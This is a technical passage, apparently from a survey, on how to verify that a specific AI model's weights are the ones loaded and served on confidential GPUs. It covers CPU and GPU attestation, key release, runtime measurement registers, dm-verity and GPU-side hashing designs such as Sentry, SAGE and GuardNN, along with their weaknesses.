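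Using the same nonce for the CPU and the GPUs shows only that both answered the same request. A stronger method uses the 64-byte field that Intel and AMD CPU attestation reports reserve for data supplied by software in the VM. The software computes the hash H(n ‖ g₁ ‖ … ‖ g₈), where n is the verifier's nonce and g₁ to g₈ are the eight GPU reports, and requests a CPU report containing the result. The verifier repeats the calculation and rejects the evidence if the values differ. Replacing a GPU report then requires a new CPU report from that VM.

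The digest shows only that software in this VM collected the reports. Whether the VM sends its weights to the same GPUs depends on the encrypted session. The SPDM key exchange authenticates the device by its certificate, so the software can check that the GPU at the other end of the session is the one that signed the report. An outside verifier can't observe this check and has to trust the driver and the software that performs it, so the CPU's evidence must cover both. Otherwise a modified driver could collect a report from one GPU and negotiate keys with another.

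| Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| GPU reports only | Altered software in the VM, including the driver |
| CPU report only | A GPU with outdated firmware or without confidential mode, unless the measured software checks it |
| Both, verified separately | Reports from GPUs that the VM does not use |
| Both tied together, with the driver and checking software measured | Wrong weights, if the measured software does not check them |

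The relying party should also check which parts of a combined result came from real hardware. clauverjat's log ends with a successful overall result but lists the CPU part as a test environment, so only the GPU part is evidence about an actual device.

### Stolen signing keys

A valid signature is evidence of a genuine GPU only if the private key has never left the chip. Gu and colleagues, citing NVIDIA's patents, write that only a security processor inside the GPU can access the fixed identity key. A remote verifier cannot test this. Anyone who extracted a GPU's attestation key could sign a report with any nonce and measurements without using the GPU. They would know which measurements to include, because NVIDIA publishes the reference values. The checks in clauverjat's log would all succeed, except the version comparison if the forger reported different versions from the local driver.

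The damage depends on which key someone steals. An attestation key lets the thief imitate one GPU. That GPU's identity key also lets the thief certify new attestation keys for it. With the key of NVIDIA's provisioning authority, a thief could create genuine-looking identities for any number of GPUs that don't exist.

A stolen key stays usable until NVIDIA learns of the theft and revokes the key's certificate. Waiting for expiry won't help, because the certificate chain for the GPUs' reports in Intel's sample token expires on 31 December 9999. A revocation status of "good" means only that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificate. A verifier that keeps records could notice the same device number in two data centres at once, or accept only device numbers from the operator's inventory. These checks would catch careless copying, but not a thief who uses one stolen key in place of the GPU it came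 from.

The same problem applies to the CPU's signing key, and tying the reports together doesn't solve it. A forger with that key could collect real GPU reports, compute the correct digest over them, and sign a CPU report listing approved software that isn't running.

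## Trusting attested software to load the right weights

Because the GPU's attestation report leaves out the weights, operators of confidential systems usually rely on the CPU's report instead. It identifies software in the confidential VM, and the operator trusts this software, the attested loader, to check the weights and send the right ones to the GPU. The argument has five premises:

1. The CPU's report identifies the software in the VM.
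2. That software compares the weights' digest with the correct reference value.
3. It loads the bytes that it checked.
4. Nothing else in the VM can alter the weights.
5. The GPU that receives the weights is the one that passed attestation.

If all five are true, the GPU should hold the developer's weights, in whatever form the loader puts them. The inference engine decides which tensors the kernels read, and the CPU's report can identify the engine. Someone who reviews the engine's code and settings could therefore rule out that a correct copy goes unused while another model answers, which a digest of GPU memory can't do.

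### What the CPU's report identifies

According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, Intel's TDX records a VM's firmware in one register at launch and the rest of the boot chain in runtime measurement registers. On Google's AMD SEV-SNP machines, AMD's hardware report covers the hardware and firmware, but the bootloader and kernel measurements come from a virtual security module that Google manages in software. A verifier who relies on those measurements has to trust Google as well as AMD.

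A boot measurement doesn't cover programs that start later. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in c8s, the company's version of Kubernetes for confidential VMs. Two pods (groups of containers that run together) on one machine have the same attestation even if they run different containers, so one could serve the developer's model and the other the 8-bit substitute. The usual reply is that measured software can check whatever it starts. For example, before mounting the weights, Tinfoil's boot process compares its configuration file with a hash in the kernel command line, which the CPU has already measured.

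A measurement also identifies a program without showing what the program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the parties audit the source code and then check that the running program was built from it. In a reproducible build, each party compiles the source and compares its result with the published program. This works only if compiling the program, building the container image and packaging the VM image each give the same output every time. Tinfoil considers rebuilding too slow for every connection, so GitHub's servers build its software and Tinfoil's users compare the VM's measurements with those in a public log. The log shows which program GitHub built, but Tinfoil notes that it doesn't by itself show that the program matches the published source, so somebody still has to rebuild the program from time to time.

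The list of approved measurements can be wrong too. A May 2026 Red Hat guide uses a kernel parameter that lets users inspect attestation tokens, but warns against using it in production because it can make the workload vulnerable. The guide's command for generating reference values includes the same parameter, so a verifier who kept those values after testing would approve the weaker configuration.

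### Loading the model that the software checked

The loader's measurement may not identify the model it loads. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader, which contains nothing specific to one model and rarely needs to change. Its measurement is the same whether it loads the 16-bit model or the 8-bit substitute, so the evidence has to identify the weights separately, through a digest or an encryption key.

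Even a loader that compares the right digest could read the file again and receive different bytes. Hashing a private copy or verifying every disk read prevents this, but neither stops the software from checking one model and running another. Suppose the VM has a verified volume containing the 140 GB model, but the engine's startup settings make it download the 8-bit version from elsewhere. The kernel would raise no error because the engine would never read the verified volume. The engine could also read the verified files and quantize the weights while loading them onto the GPU.

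Both cases depend on settings, so the evidence has to cover the settings as well as the program. In Confidential AI's design, a pod that runs the approved image with different arguments doesn't receive the key to the weights. This answers the objection well if whoever approves the arguments has checked what those arguments do.

### Other software in the VM

The premise that nothing else in the VM can alter the weights is the hardest to support, because the launch measurement describes only how the VM started and doesn't change if an attacker exploits a bug later. Programs that never handle the weights may also put them at risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the VM's clients for key management, encrypted connections and domain names all process data that an attacker on the host could supply. They also warn against running the VM in debug mode, which lets an attacker monitor or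 debug it, so a verifier has to reject reports from VMs in this mode.

Operators can reduce the risk by putting less software in the VM. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a minimal guest operating system for this purpose. Leaving out remote login matters especially when the provider runs the VM, because an administrator could otherwise log in and overwrite the weights after the check. A verifier can confirm that the approved image has no remote login.

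The inference engine and the libraries it uses have to stay, however. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for its container design lists vulnerable inference code among the risks the design doesn't cover. Support for this premise therefore comes from testing and reviewing code, and a signed report can show only that the VM started with the reviewed code.

### The GPU that receives the weights

The VM could still collect a report from one GPU and send the weights to another, so the last premise requires both a measured driver and linked CPU and GPU reports. Google Cloud recommends Secure Boot, which allows only signed GPU drivers to load, because GPU attestation starts with an official driver.

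A loader might also skip the GPU check and continue with an ordinary GPU. If a key broker requires evidence from both the CPU and the GPU, a VM whose loader skips the check won't receive the key. Red Hat's default policy requires both but sets no reference values of its own for the GPU. It relies on NVIDIA's service to validate the GPU evidence, so a mistake there would pass through to the broker.

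### Recording the digest in a runtime measurement register

One way to identify the weights is to add their digests to a runtime measurement register after the VM has started. Google Cloud users can do this on TDX machines with RTMR3. As with SPDM's hash-extend measurement, the register's value depends on every digest added so far and on their order.

For each of the 30 shards in the running example, the loader would hash a private copy, extend the register with the digest, and then build the tensors from that copy.

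A verifier then requests a CPU report with a fresh nonce. It starts from the register's initial value, adds the 30 published digests in the same order, and compares the result with the value in the report. If the loader also records the engine and its settings, the verifier needs those digests too, usually from a log that the VM supplies. The verifier doesn't have to trust the log, because a log with a false entry wouldn't reproduce the register's value.

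The processor doesn't check where a digest came from, though. A provider's program could extend the register with the developer's 30 digests and then load the 8-bit model, and the verifier's comparison would succeed. The register is useful only if the launch measurement identifies a loader that records what it loads, and that loader runs before any program that might record something else. A later program then can't hide an unapproved model, because it can add the correct digests after the 8-bit model's digest but can't remove that digest without restarting the VM.

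Replacing a model while the VM runs is awkward for the same reason. The register would then depend on both models' digests, and the verifier would have to trust that the software had stopped using the old model.

Cohere, an AI developer, tells users verifying a deployment that RTMR3 holds workload-specific measurements, such as those of the inference stack and configuration. A user who wants to know which weights are running should check whether that configuration includes the weights' digest. Google Cloud describes RTMRs only for TDX. With AMD's SEV-SNP, software can put a digest in the attestation report's field for its own data, but it can put something else there in the next report, so the field keeps no history.

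### Releasing a key only to approved software

Another way to identify the weights is to encrypt them and control who gets the key. In the procedure that Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline, the developer stores the encrypted model outside the VM and gives the key to a key management service. The VM sends the service an attestation report that contains a temporary public key. If the service accepts the report, it encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, so only that VM can read it. A service that releases keys this way is often called a key broker.

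This can help identify the model as well as keep it secret. Suppose the developer encrypts one model, M, with key K, using an authenticated method such as AES-GCM, and never uses K for anything else. If the VM decrypts the files with K and every authentication tag is valid, someone who holds K encrypted them. If only the developer and the approved software hold K, and the approved software never encrypts anything with it, the decrypted weights must be M.

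This inference can fail in several ways. AES-GCM can protect at most about 69 GB in one message, so the developer has to split the 140 GB model into at least three messages or, more naturally, encrypt each shard separately with its own tag. The host could then swap two shards or omit one undetected, unless the tags also cover each shard's number and the VM knows how many shards to expect. If the developer encrypted last month's checkpoint with the same key, its files will also pass, so each version needs its own key or a version label that the tag covers and the loader checks.

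Encryption without authentication doesn't identify the weights, because decryption gives a result for any input. Linux disk encryption commonly uses a mode called XTS, which has no authentication tags. If the host changes part of an encrypted weight file, each affected 16-byte block, which holds eight weights in a 2-byte format, decrypts to unpredictable data without an error. With the wrong key, the whole file would decrypt to nonsense, and the loader would probably notice because it couldn't read the header. But a readable header doesn't show that the tensors after it are intact. This is why Tinfoil treats secrecy and integrity separately. It can encrypt a private model's disk with dm-crypt, the Linux disk encryption feature, while dm-verity checks the contents.

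Key release also has limits that better encryption wouldn't remove. A VM that has the key can decrypt M and then serve another model, so the broker's decision to release the key shows that the VM could load M, but the only evidence that it did is the VM's approved code. The broker can identify the software that asked for the key from the VM's report, but end users have no assurance about that software unless they see the report or trust the broker.

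The key service can be a weak point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account could release the key to other software with a simple change to the access policy. Attackers could also start an old VM image with a known flaw if the service still accepts its measurement. Once they have K, they can encrypt altered weights with valid tags. Signing the model's digests would prevent this, since the loader could check the signature without holding the key that created it.

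### Designs based on key release

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design for others to implement, along with its risks. Their main concern is secrecy. They ask for "strong encryption" that makes the stored weights unreadable without the key. An implementer who also wants to identify the weights therefore has to choose an authenticated encryption method and decide what its tags cover. The paper gives more detailed support for the premise about identifying software, through its advice on audits and builds, than for the premise about checking the model.

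NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture applies key release to Kubernetes using Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs each pod in its own small VM. The CPU's report describes a single pod's VM, which avoids c8s's problem of one attestation covering a whole machine. The model stays encrypted until a key broker has verified the VM and the GPU. NVIDIA claims that this hides the weights from the infrastructure's owner and shows that the expected software is running before the key is released.

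Relying on attested software to load the right weights protects the model's developer better than it protects the model's users. In the container design, the model provider supplies the serving code and defines the approved measurements, and NVIDIA lists a malicious workload image from the provider among the remaining threats. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for ordinary confidential VMs, the provider controls the whole guest image. A provider could therefore approve an image that serves a cheaper model, and the attestation evidence would still be genuine. NVIDIA suggests source review, outside audits or reproducible builds for deployments that need more assurance.

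In Red Hat's version of this design, a positive result may include little. Its token contains ratings for eight groups of properties, such as hardware, executables and the file system, and a rating from 2 to 31 is affirming. In the sample token, the CPU and the GPU both have the overall status "affirming", although the file system's rating is 0 for each. The sample program only adds vectors, so it had no weights to check. An operator who reused the same policy for a model could get the same status whatever weight files the VM loaded. Red Hat's platform also attaches only one confidential GPU to a pod, which is not enough for the 140 GB model.

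The confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026, for developers whose models run on customers' machines. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, a VM first requests a single-use challenge from a broker. It then returns evidence that ties the challenge to a measurement of the running software and a key for the reply. The broker checks the evidence and encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only that VM can read it. The developer decides whether to require GPU evidence and can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

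OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers, and that two independent builds of its software development kit matched across 5,948 files. The matching builds help identify the software, because others can compare their own builds with what OPAQUE publishes, but they provide no evidence about weights.

The public demo leaves most of the hardware untested. Help Net Security found that it runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary Python process, with artificial evidence and a placeholder for the key. All 91 checks in the test suite pass, but they test whether the code follows the protocol's logic, using artificial certificates and skipping cryptographic verification of the GPU. A developer would still need to test the machine that will run the model, including whether the key is withheld when the GPU's evidence is missing.

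### A service that commits to the weights at launch

Tinfoil identifies public models through the launch measurement, so it doesn't need a runtime register or an encryption key for this. Its open-source tool, Modelwrap, downloads a specified version of a model from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and checks the files against the site's checksums. It packs them into a read-only disk image, builds the tree of digests and outputs the root hash. Tinfoil puts this hash in the VM's kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers before the VM has read any weights. The kernel then uses dm-verity to check each block against the hash.

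If the model is public, anyone can run Modelwrap on the same version and compare the root hash with the one in the attestation evidence. Tinfoil built the image for a 183 GB model in 4 minutes 5 seconds, so the 140 GB model should take about 3 minutes on similar hardware, plus the download. Users of a private model can confirm only that the root hash is the same as last time, which shows that the model hasn't changed but not which model it is.

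The three ways of identifying weights differ in what happens when an operator changes the model.

| Method | Where the evidence identifies the model | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
| Root hash at launch | The launch measurement | The VM needs a new launch, with a new measurement |
| Runtime register | The register and its log | The evidence includes both models |
| Key release | The key that the broker released | The VM needs another key, unless the new model isn't encrypted |

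Tinfoil uses dm-verity to prevent the VM from reading altered weights from the verified volume. This is narrower than the company's claim that its method can "cryptographically guarantee that we are serving a specific, untampered set of weights". Tinfoil notes that dm-verity is "out of the path" once the weights are in GPU memory. Whether the GPU serves those weights depends on vLLM, the rest of the VM and the settings in Tinfoil's configuration file. Tinfoil uses an unmodified vLLM, so users at least don't have to review a private version of it.

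### When attestation identifies the model

*AI Attestation*, by the security company Fortanix, makes the broader claim that attestation can prove which model is serving a user's requests. According to Fortanix, the workload's measurement includes the model's weights and configuration, so a user can compare that measurement with the expected one.

Fortanix's reason applies if the weights are part of the measured image, or if the image contains their digest and software that enforces it, as Tinfoil's does. It doesn't apply to c8s's launch measurements, which leave out the containers, or to a generic loader, whose measurement is the same for every model, unless a register or a key identifies the weights. Adding the GPU's report doesn't help, because that report leaves out the weights.

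Trusting a "yes" also requires the user to have the right reference value. Fortanix warns that a valid report checked against incorrect values gives false assurance. The answer depends on the other premises too, especially that the software loads the weights it checked and that nothing else in the VM changes them.

Even then, the report doesn't show that the VM it describes handles the user's requests. A provider could show a report from a properly configured VM and send the requests to another server. To prevent this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a method in which the user's software verifies the report and then encrypts each request with a public key from the report, so only that VM can decrypt it. The reviewer must also check that the VM's code doesn't forward the request to another model.

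OPAQUE (2026), which also sells confidential computing, writes more cautiously that having an open-weight model's weights and controlling the machines "does not prove that an approved model ran unmodified". The company offers TRACE, a standard format for evidence about what software ran and which policies applied. A common format would make evidence from different providers easier to compare, but the evidence can be no better than the measurements that go into it.

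A user who has confirmed every premise can reasonably conclude that the eight GPUs received the developer's weights. The user must infer this from trusted code, because none of these designs computes a digest of the resident weights. If a bug in vLLM put one GPU's slice in the wrong place, the launch measurement, the register, the root hash and the released key would all still be correct.

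## Hashing the weights inside GPU memory

A GPU-side measurement is a digest computed from the weights after they reach the GPU, so it can expose errors that attested loading software misses, such as a slice in the wrong place. By then the weights are in hundreds of separate tensors spread over GPU memory. A program has to find them all and hash 17.5 GB on each GPU quickly enough that operators don't skip the check.

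### How Sentry hashes scattered tensors

Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi's system for hashing tensors after they arrive in GPU memory, has to work around the way PyTorch allocates that memory. PyTorch keeps each tensor in one contiguous block but puts the block in the smallest free space that fits, so consecutive layers can end up far apart. An ordinary hash function also runs poorly on a GPU because each step needs the result of the previous one, leaving thousands of threads idle. Sentry therefore uses two constructions that let threads hash separate blocks at the same time.

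In a **Merkle tree**, each thread hashes one block of 8,192 bytes into a digest. The program then hashes the digests in pairs and repeats this until one remains. A 17.5 GB slice has about 2.1 million blocks, so the tree has 22 levels of pairing. In Sentry, a group of 512 threads covers ten levels at once by turning 1,024 digests into one, so three rounds are enough for the whole slice. If one block changes later, the program has to recompute only the digests on the path from that block to the top.

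**Lattice hashing** adds the block digests together instead. Sentry treats each 64-byte digest as 32 separate 16-bit numbers and discards any overflow, so 60,000 plus 10,000 gives 4,464. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, the GPU can add the small layers' digests to the total while it is still working on the large layers. When a block changes, the program updates the total by subtracting the block's old digest and adding its new one.

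The same property would let someone swap two blocks unnoticed, so Sentry attaches an index to each block before hashing it. Gan and Ghodsi describe this as the block's index, but their pseudocode for hashing layer by layer attaches the layer's number. Code that followed the pseudocode would give the same total if two blocks within a layer were swapped. An attacker who can vary many blocks may also find changes that cancel out in the total, so a lattice hash needs a longer digest than an ordinary hash for the same protection. Operators who expect deliberate tampering should have a cryptographer review the 64-byte length before relying on it.

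Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of reading the scattered tensors, which work with either construction.

| Layout | What the program does | Extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | Copies all tensors into one buffer and hashes the buffer | 8,623 MB |
| Per-layer | Hashes each tensor separately, then combines the digests | 54 MB |
| In-place | Gives threads a table of addresses, so each reads its block where it lies | 54 MB |

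The coalesced layout needs as much extra memory as the model itself. On each GPU in the running example, it would take another 17.5 GB that the engine could otherwise use for working data, while the in-place layout would need about 110 MB. The per-layer layout helps identify which layer changed, for example after fine-tuning that should have left most layers unchanged.

### Sentry's speed and its assumptions

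Gan and Ghodsi ran most of their tests on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory, and compared it with a 64-core AMD processor. Their models included two image classifiers, ResNet152 and VGG19, and the language models BERT and GPT-2. The largest, GPT2-XL, is small by current standards.

In-place Merkle hashing was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the processor. The lowest figure is for GPT-2 with the hash function SHA-256, and the highest is for GPT2-XL with SHA-3. Across all layouts and models, SHA-256 ran only 1.1 to 30 times as fast, because processors have special instructions for it. An A100, a data-centre GPU, did better, reaching 52.4 times the processor's speed on GPT2-XL with SHA-256.

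The comparison somewhat favours the GPU because the baseline hashes the model as one stream, which can't be split across the processor's 64 cores. A Merkle tree on the processor would narrow the gap, but the GPU is still fast enough for practical use. If the 269-fold gain is relative to the 26 seconds that GPT2-XL took on the processor in the slowest case, the GPU needed about 0.1 seconds, and a 17.5 GB slice would take about 0.2 seconds.

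Per-layer hashing time depends on the number of tensors as well as their size. Hashing took longer for ResNet152, which has 932 tensors, than for VGG19, which has 38 tensors but 2.4 times as many parameters.

Sentry produced identical digests on four types of GPU, so a developer could publish one value for all of them if everyone uses the same hash function, block size and layout. That value would differ from the SHA-256 digest of the weight file, because the tree is a different calculation over different bytes. To sign a digest, Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory and signs there, which takes about 9 milliseconds. A program that could read that memory could steal the key, so developers should sign on a machine that runs nothing else.

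Gan and Ghodsi assume that tampering happens before the weights reach the GPU and that the user runs the check honestly. These assumptions fit a company that downloads a model for its own use, but not a provider who has loaded an 8-bit substitute and wants to hide it from customers. Their experiments read the weights from storage through main memory, but this doesn't weaken the digest because Sentry computes it after the tensors reach the GPU.

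### What the Intel Labs framework hashes

Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, also compute digests on the GPU. A table in their paper lists GPU hashing, faster verification and PyTorch integration as available now. Hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification depend on future hardware with TDX Connect, Intel's version of the direct encrypted device link. Their threat model counts TDX Connect among the trusted components, so an operator who deploys only the available parts doesn't get the protection the threat model describes.

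The finished parts are SHA-256 and SHA-384 hashing programs tuned for Intel's Xe GPUs, and code that connects them to PyTorch and to Atlas, a tool for tracking a model's origins. The Rust and Python sample code reads the weight file into main memory and uses these programs to hash that copy. The PyTorch loader reads the file a second time, also into main memory, so the weights still have to be copied to the GPU after the check. The digest therefore describes a temporary copy rather than the weights the GPU holds.

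Their method for models larger than the GPU's memory also hashes a temporary copy. It loads one chunk into GPU memory, hashes it and frees the memory before loading the next.

Another weakness of the printed Python code is that it marks the model as verified as soon as it has a digest. It checks signatures only if the caller supplies the signers' keys, so any file passes if the caller leaves them out.

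Spoczynski and Melara claim a latency of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. They give GPU memory bandwidth as up to 3 TB per second, so the claim is conceivable for data already on the GPU. But they put PCIe 5.0 at 32 GB per second, so one gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds to reach the GPU. The listed code has to send all the data over that link first, which would take at least 4.4 seconds for 140 GB over one connection. This limit is compatible with their broader claim that the time to check a 100 GB model falls from minutes to seconds.

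The hashing programs could still be useful for a GPU-side measurement. They would have to take the addresses of resident tensors as input, as Sentry's do, and the engine would have to use those same tensors afterwards.

### Who ran the hashing program

Suppose the confidential VM runs a program like Sentry's on each of the eight GPUs, and every digest matches. A user told of this result has to trust that the software in the VM launched the real hashing program, gave it the right addresses, and reported what it returned. A dishonest provider could skip the hashing and report the developer's published 32-byte digest. The provider could also point the program at a correct 16-bit copy that sits idle while the 8-bit model answers requests.

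A nonce helps only against the simplest of these tricks, reusing an old answer. The verifier sends a random value and asks for a digest of that value followed by the weights. The verifier needs the weights too, to compute the expected result. The provider can still compute the right digest from a copy on disk while running a different model, so the exchange proves only that the provider has the developer's model somewhere.

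Timing can narrow down where the copy is. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) proposes a test that distinguishes data in GPU memory from data elsewhere by how fast the GPU can hash it. Reading 17.5 GB takes about 23 milliseconds at the RTX A6000's 768 GB per second, but about 550 milliseconds over a 32 GB per second PCIe link, so a provider who kept the correct weights in main memory would answer noticeably late. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators rather than proofs, and a fast answer would not show that the model's kernels use the tested weights.

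A GPU-side digest is more convincing if the CPU's attestation report covers the hashing program, the driver and the engine. It can then detect accidental faults in loading and transfer, which the report alone can't do. But anyone who can modify software in the running VM can still falsify the digest. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that builds on such a digest. Protected software hashes the base model and its adapter once at startup and refers to that digest in later signed statements about individual answers. Each signature ties an answer to the recorded digest, but whether the weights behind the answer still match that digest depends on the software that made the record.

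### Using time as evidence

A checker who can't trust the software on the machine might still trust a clock. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, built a check of this kind for NVIDIA's A100, which comes from the generation before confidential GPUs. Their verifier runs in an SGX enclave, a protected part of an Intel processor's memory that the operating system can't read. The procedure has four steps:

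1. The enclave sends a checking program to the GPU, together with fresh random values.
2. The program reads its own code in an unpredictable order and combines what it reads into a checksum.
3. The enclave measures how long the answer takes and compares it with a checksum that it calculates itself.
4. If the answer is correct and on time, the two sides agree on a key. The program hashes the user's GPU code, and the enclave sends the data to the GPU under that key.

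The checksum has to use the GPU's full capacity, because an attacker could use any spare capacity to hide a modification. SAGE occupies all 108 of the A100's multiprocessors, the groups of cores that run threads, and all their registers, the fastest storage on the chip. An altered program that needs more registers has to use shared memory, where an access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of 4. The checksum also reads in random order, so the attacker has to check whether each read would hit code they changed.

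An attacker might also run one copy of the program while calculating the checksum over another, a weakness that also affects self-checking software on ordinary processors. SAGE counters this with instructions that change according to the current checksum, so the attacker has to keep both copies synchronized, which takes extra time.

Ivanov and colleagues first tested a version without the changing instructions. The checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and they set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. With one extra instruction that does nothing, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds over the limit, so the enclave would have detected it. About 0.5% of honest runs also exceed the limit, and the enclave then repeats the test.

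With the changing instructions, the program reached only 75% of the GPU's peak performance, because the GPU kept waiting for the altered code to load. An attacker could use some of that idle capacity. A fourth version reached 100%, but the processor then took 8 to 39 minutes to calculate the expected checksum, which Ivanov and colleagues consider impractical. None of their versions combined full speed, changing instructions and quick verification.

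They also estimate a probability of 0.082 that a given memory location never enters the checksum. They call this negligible, though it is about one in twelve, and the formula they print gives about 0.15. Repeating the test with new random values for three independent rounds would reduce the 0.082 chance to about 0.06%.

The more important limit for weights is that SAGE hashes code, not weights. The weights arrive through the authenticated transfer, so the GPU receives whatever the enclave sent, but the enclave still has to check them first. The checking program already contains SHA-256, so it could in principle hash the weights in GPU memory too, but Ivanov and colleagues didn't test this.

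Their assumptions are also hard to meet on a rented server with eight GPUs. The verifier has to run on the same machine and know the exact GPU model and clock speed, so that a faster GPU can't answer for a slower one. For several GPUs, they suggest establishing trust one GPU at a time, starting with the most powerful, while keeping the earlier checks active. The NVIDIA driver and runtime library also have to be trustworthy, although they run outside the enclave on a host that the attacker otherwise controls.

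### What a hardware-signed measurement would need

If the GPU's own security hardware measured and signed the weights, software in the VM couldn't invent the result. *BOLT* (2025) describes the usual accelerator report, which covers the verifier's challenge, a firmware hash and a device identifier. A measurement of the weights would add two items:

s = Sign(n ‖ d ‖ f ‖ L ‖ m)

Here n is the verifier's nonce, d identifies the GPU, f is the firmware measurement, L is a list of memory ranges, and m is a digest of the contents of those ranges. The SPDM protocol already has general-purpose fields that could carry L and m. The security processor on the GPU would probably be too slow to read 17.5 GB itself, so the firmware would have to start an NVIDIA-signed hashing program on the main compute units and keep other programs from interfering.

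The firmware has no record of which parts of memory hold weights, so the inference engine has to give it a list of the address ranges. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing theft of weights from GPU memory, describes serving engines as placing weights in large contiguous regions, in loading order, which would keep the list short. The addresses can differ each time the engine starts, so the verifier should compare the names, sizes, number types and order of the tensors instead.

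Like a list of per-tensor digests, this list should include names and shapes, because a 4×4 matrix and a 2×8 matrix can have identical bytes. In Sentry's pseudocode, the whole-model digest covers the tensors' contents in order but not their names or shapes.

Even a signed list doesn't prove which weights the model uses, because an 8-bit copy would easily fit in the memory outside the declared ranges. To rule this out, the verifier needs either evidence about the engine that chose those ranges or a GPU that lets the model's kernels read weights only from them.

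If a program changes the weights while the GPU is hashing them, the digest can mix old and new data, and a change just afterwards makes the digest out of date before anyone reads it. The GPU would therefore have to block writes to the declared ranges before hashing starts and keep blocking them while the model serves. *CloakLM* notes that inference reads the parameters on every pass but never modifies them, so the block should interfere little with serving. The GPU would also have to freeze the page tables, which translate the addresses that kernels use into physical locations. Otherwise software in the VM could leave the measured data untouched and redirect the same addresses to other data.

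Operators sometimes replace weights in a running engine, so they need a way to lift the freeze. The GPU could count how many times they lift it and include the count in its reports. A verifier who saw that the count had risen would know that the earlier digest no longer applies.

Comparing digests requires an agreed layout and reference values. Everyone has to use the same block size, tensor order and treatment of padding. For example, Sentry hashes a short final block at its actual length, so a verifier who padded it with zeros would get a different digest. Reference values are harder to establish, because each engine version, conversion and number of GPUs can leave different bytes in memory.

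Lattice hashing could reduce the number of reference values when an engine only splits the weights. Suppose a developer hashes each row of the 4×4 matrix together with the tensor's name and the row number, then adds the four digests. If each GPU does the same for the rows it holds, the totals add up to the developer's value, whether the matrix is on one GPU, two or four. The verifier would still need the list from each GPU, since the sum is the same if the GPUs hold each other's rows. The method also requires that the engine not split a hashed block, and that the verifier count a tensor only once if several GPUs hold copies of it. It doesn't work after a conversion to 8 bits, because the conversion changes the numbers.

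To produce one result for eight GPUs, each GPU would sign its own measurement with the same nonce. Software in the VM could then put a hash of the eight signed statements in the CPU's report, as it can with ordinary GPU reports. The verifier also has to know which slice of the model each GPU should hold, and the GPUs' write freezes have to overlap. If the first GPU allows writes again before the eighth has finished hashing, the evidence doesn't cover the whole model at any one moment.

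### Accelerators that measure or decrypt weights

Ivanov and colleagues describe three earlier hardware designs for protected execution on GPUs. Graviton changes the GPU's command processor so that it can attest with a device key and keep programs out of each other's memory. HIX leaves the GPU unchanged and modifies the connection between the CPU and GPU. HETEE uses a separate security controller to decide which applications can reach an accelerator. This isolation keeps other programs away from the weights, but a user also needs a measurement to know which weights are loaded.

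*GuardNN* (2020) comes closest to the signed measurement described above. One of its accelerator's instructions decrypts imported weights, places them in protected memory and, when integrity protection is on, hashes them. Another signs the hashes of the input, the output, the weights and the sequence of instructions the accelerator ran. The signature covers the instructions and their operands, so a user can check what the accelerator loaded and whether it ran the expected calculation. The memory protection replaces the freeze by detecting later changes. *MGX* (2020) also protects the accelerator's external memory against alteration, and it lets a remote user verify hashes of the network's definition and weights.

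A signed answer is stronger evidence than attestation of installed software. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) calls this stronger kind of evidence proof of execution, in which trusted hardware attests that a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output. *GuardNN* provides something similar for a neural network, but it relies on an accelerator with custom instructions, and NVIDIA would have to build the equivalent for a vLLM server on an H100. The user would also need the digest of the weights in the form in which the engine imported them.

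The GPU could also log digests of its weights at intervals for an inspector to read later. The log would be useful only if the operator couldn't edit it. Monfared and colleagues write that even the H100 has no built-in sealed logging, and that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the device's counters.

*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a chip that decrypts weights each time it fetches them. The design is for devices such as phones, in which the processor and the AI accelerator share one memory. Naskar showed the risk on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and similar machines, by recovering every weight of three models from shared memory with ordinary administrator rights and no software exploit.

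In Tessera, the weights stay encrypted in the shared memory. A unit between the memory and the accelerator intercepts each 64-byte fetch. While the data is on its way, the unit uses the address to calculate the key stream, the sequence of secret bits that decrypts the data. It then combines the key stream with the data, so plaintext exists only in the accelerator's on-chip memory.

Naskar has not built the chip. On three existing systems, software took between 4.2 and 16.8 nanoseconds to compute the key stream for one fetch, and memory took between 38.7 and 71.6 nanoseconds to respond, so the key stream should be ready before the data arrives. From these measurements, Naskar projects that the chip would reach 98.4% of the maximum memory bandwidth. This is an upper bound because the projection ignores some delays inside real memory systems.

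Tessera doesn't authenticate the weights. It encrypts them as AES-GCM does but leaves out the authentication tag, so someone who can write to the memory can flip chosen bits of a weight. Data copied from another address decrypts to nonsense because the key stream depends on the address, but the accelerator would compute with it without detecting the error. Naskar calls the missing integrity check a security-critical gap and the most urgent one to close before the design is used in production.

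| Design | What it hashes | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gan and Ghodsi | Resident tensors after loading | The software that runs the hashing program |
| Spoczynski and Melara | A temporary copy of the weight file | The same, and the later load |
| Ivanov and colleagues | GPU code | The enclave, the driver and the timing limit |
| *GuardNN* | Weights at import, inputs, outputs and instructions | The accelerator and its signing key |
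| *MGX* | The network's definition and its weights | The accelerator and its signing key |
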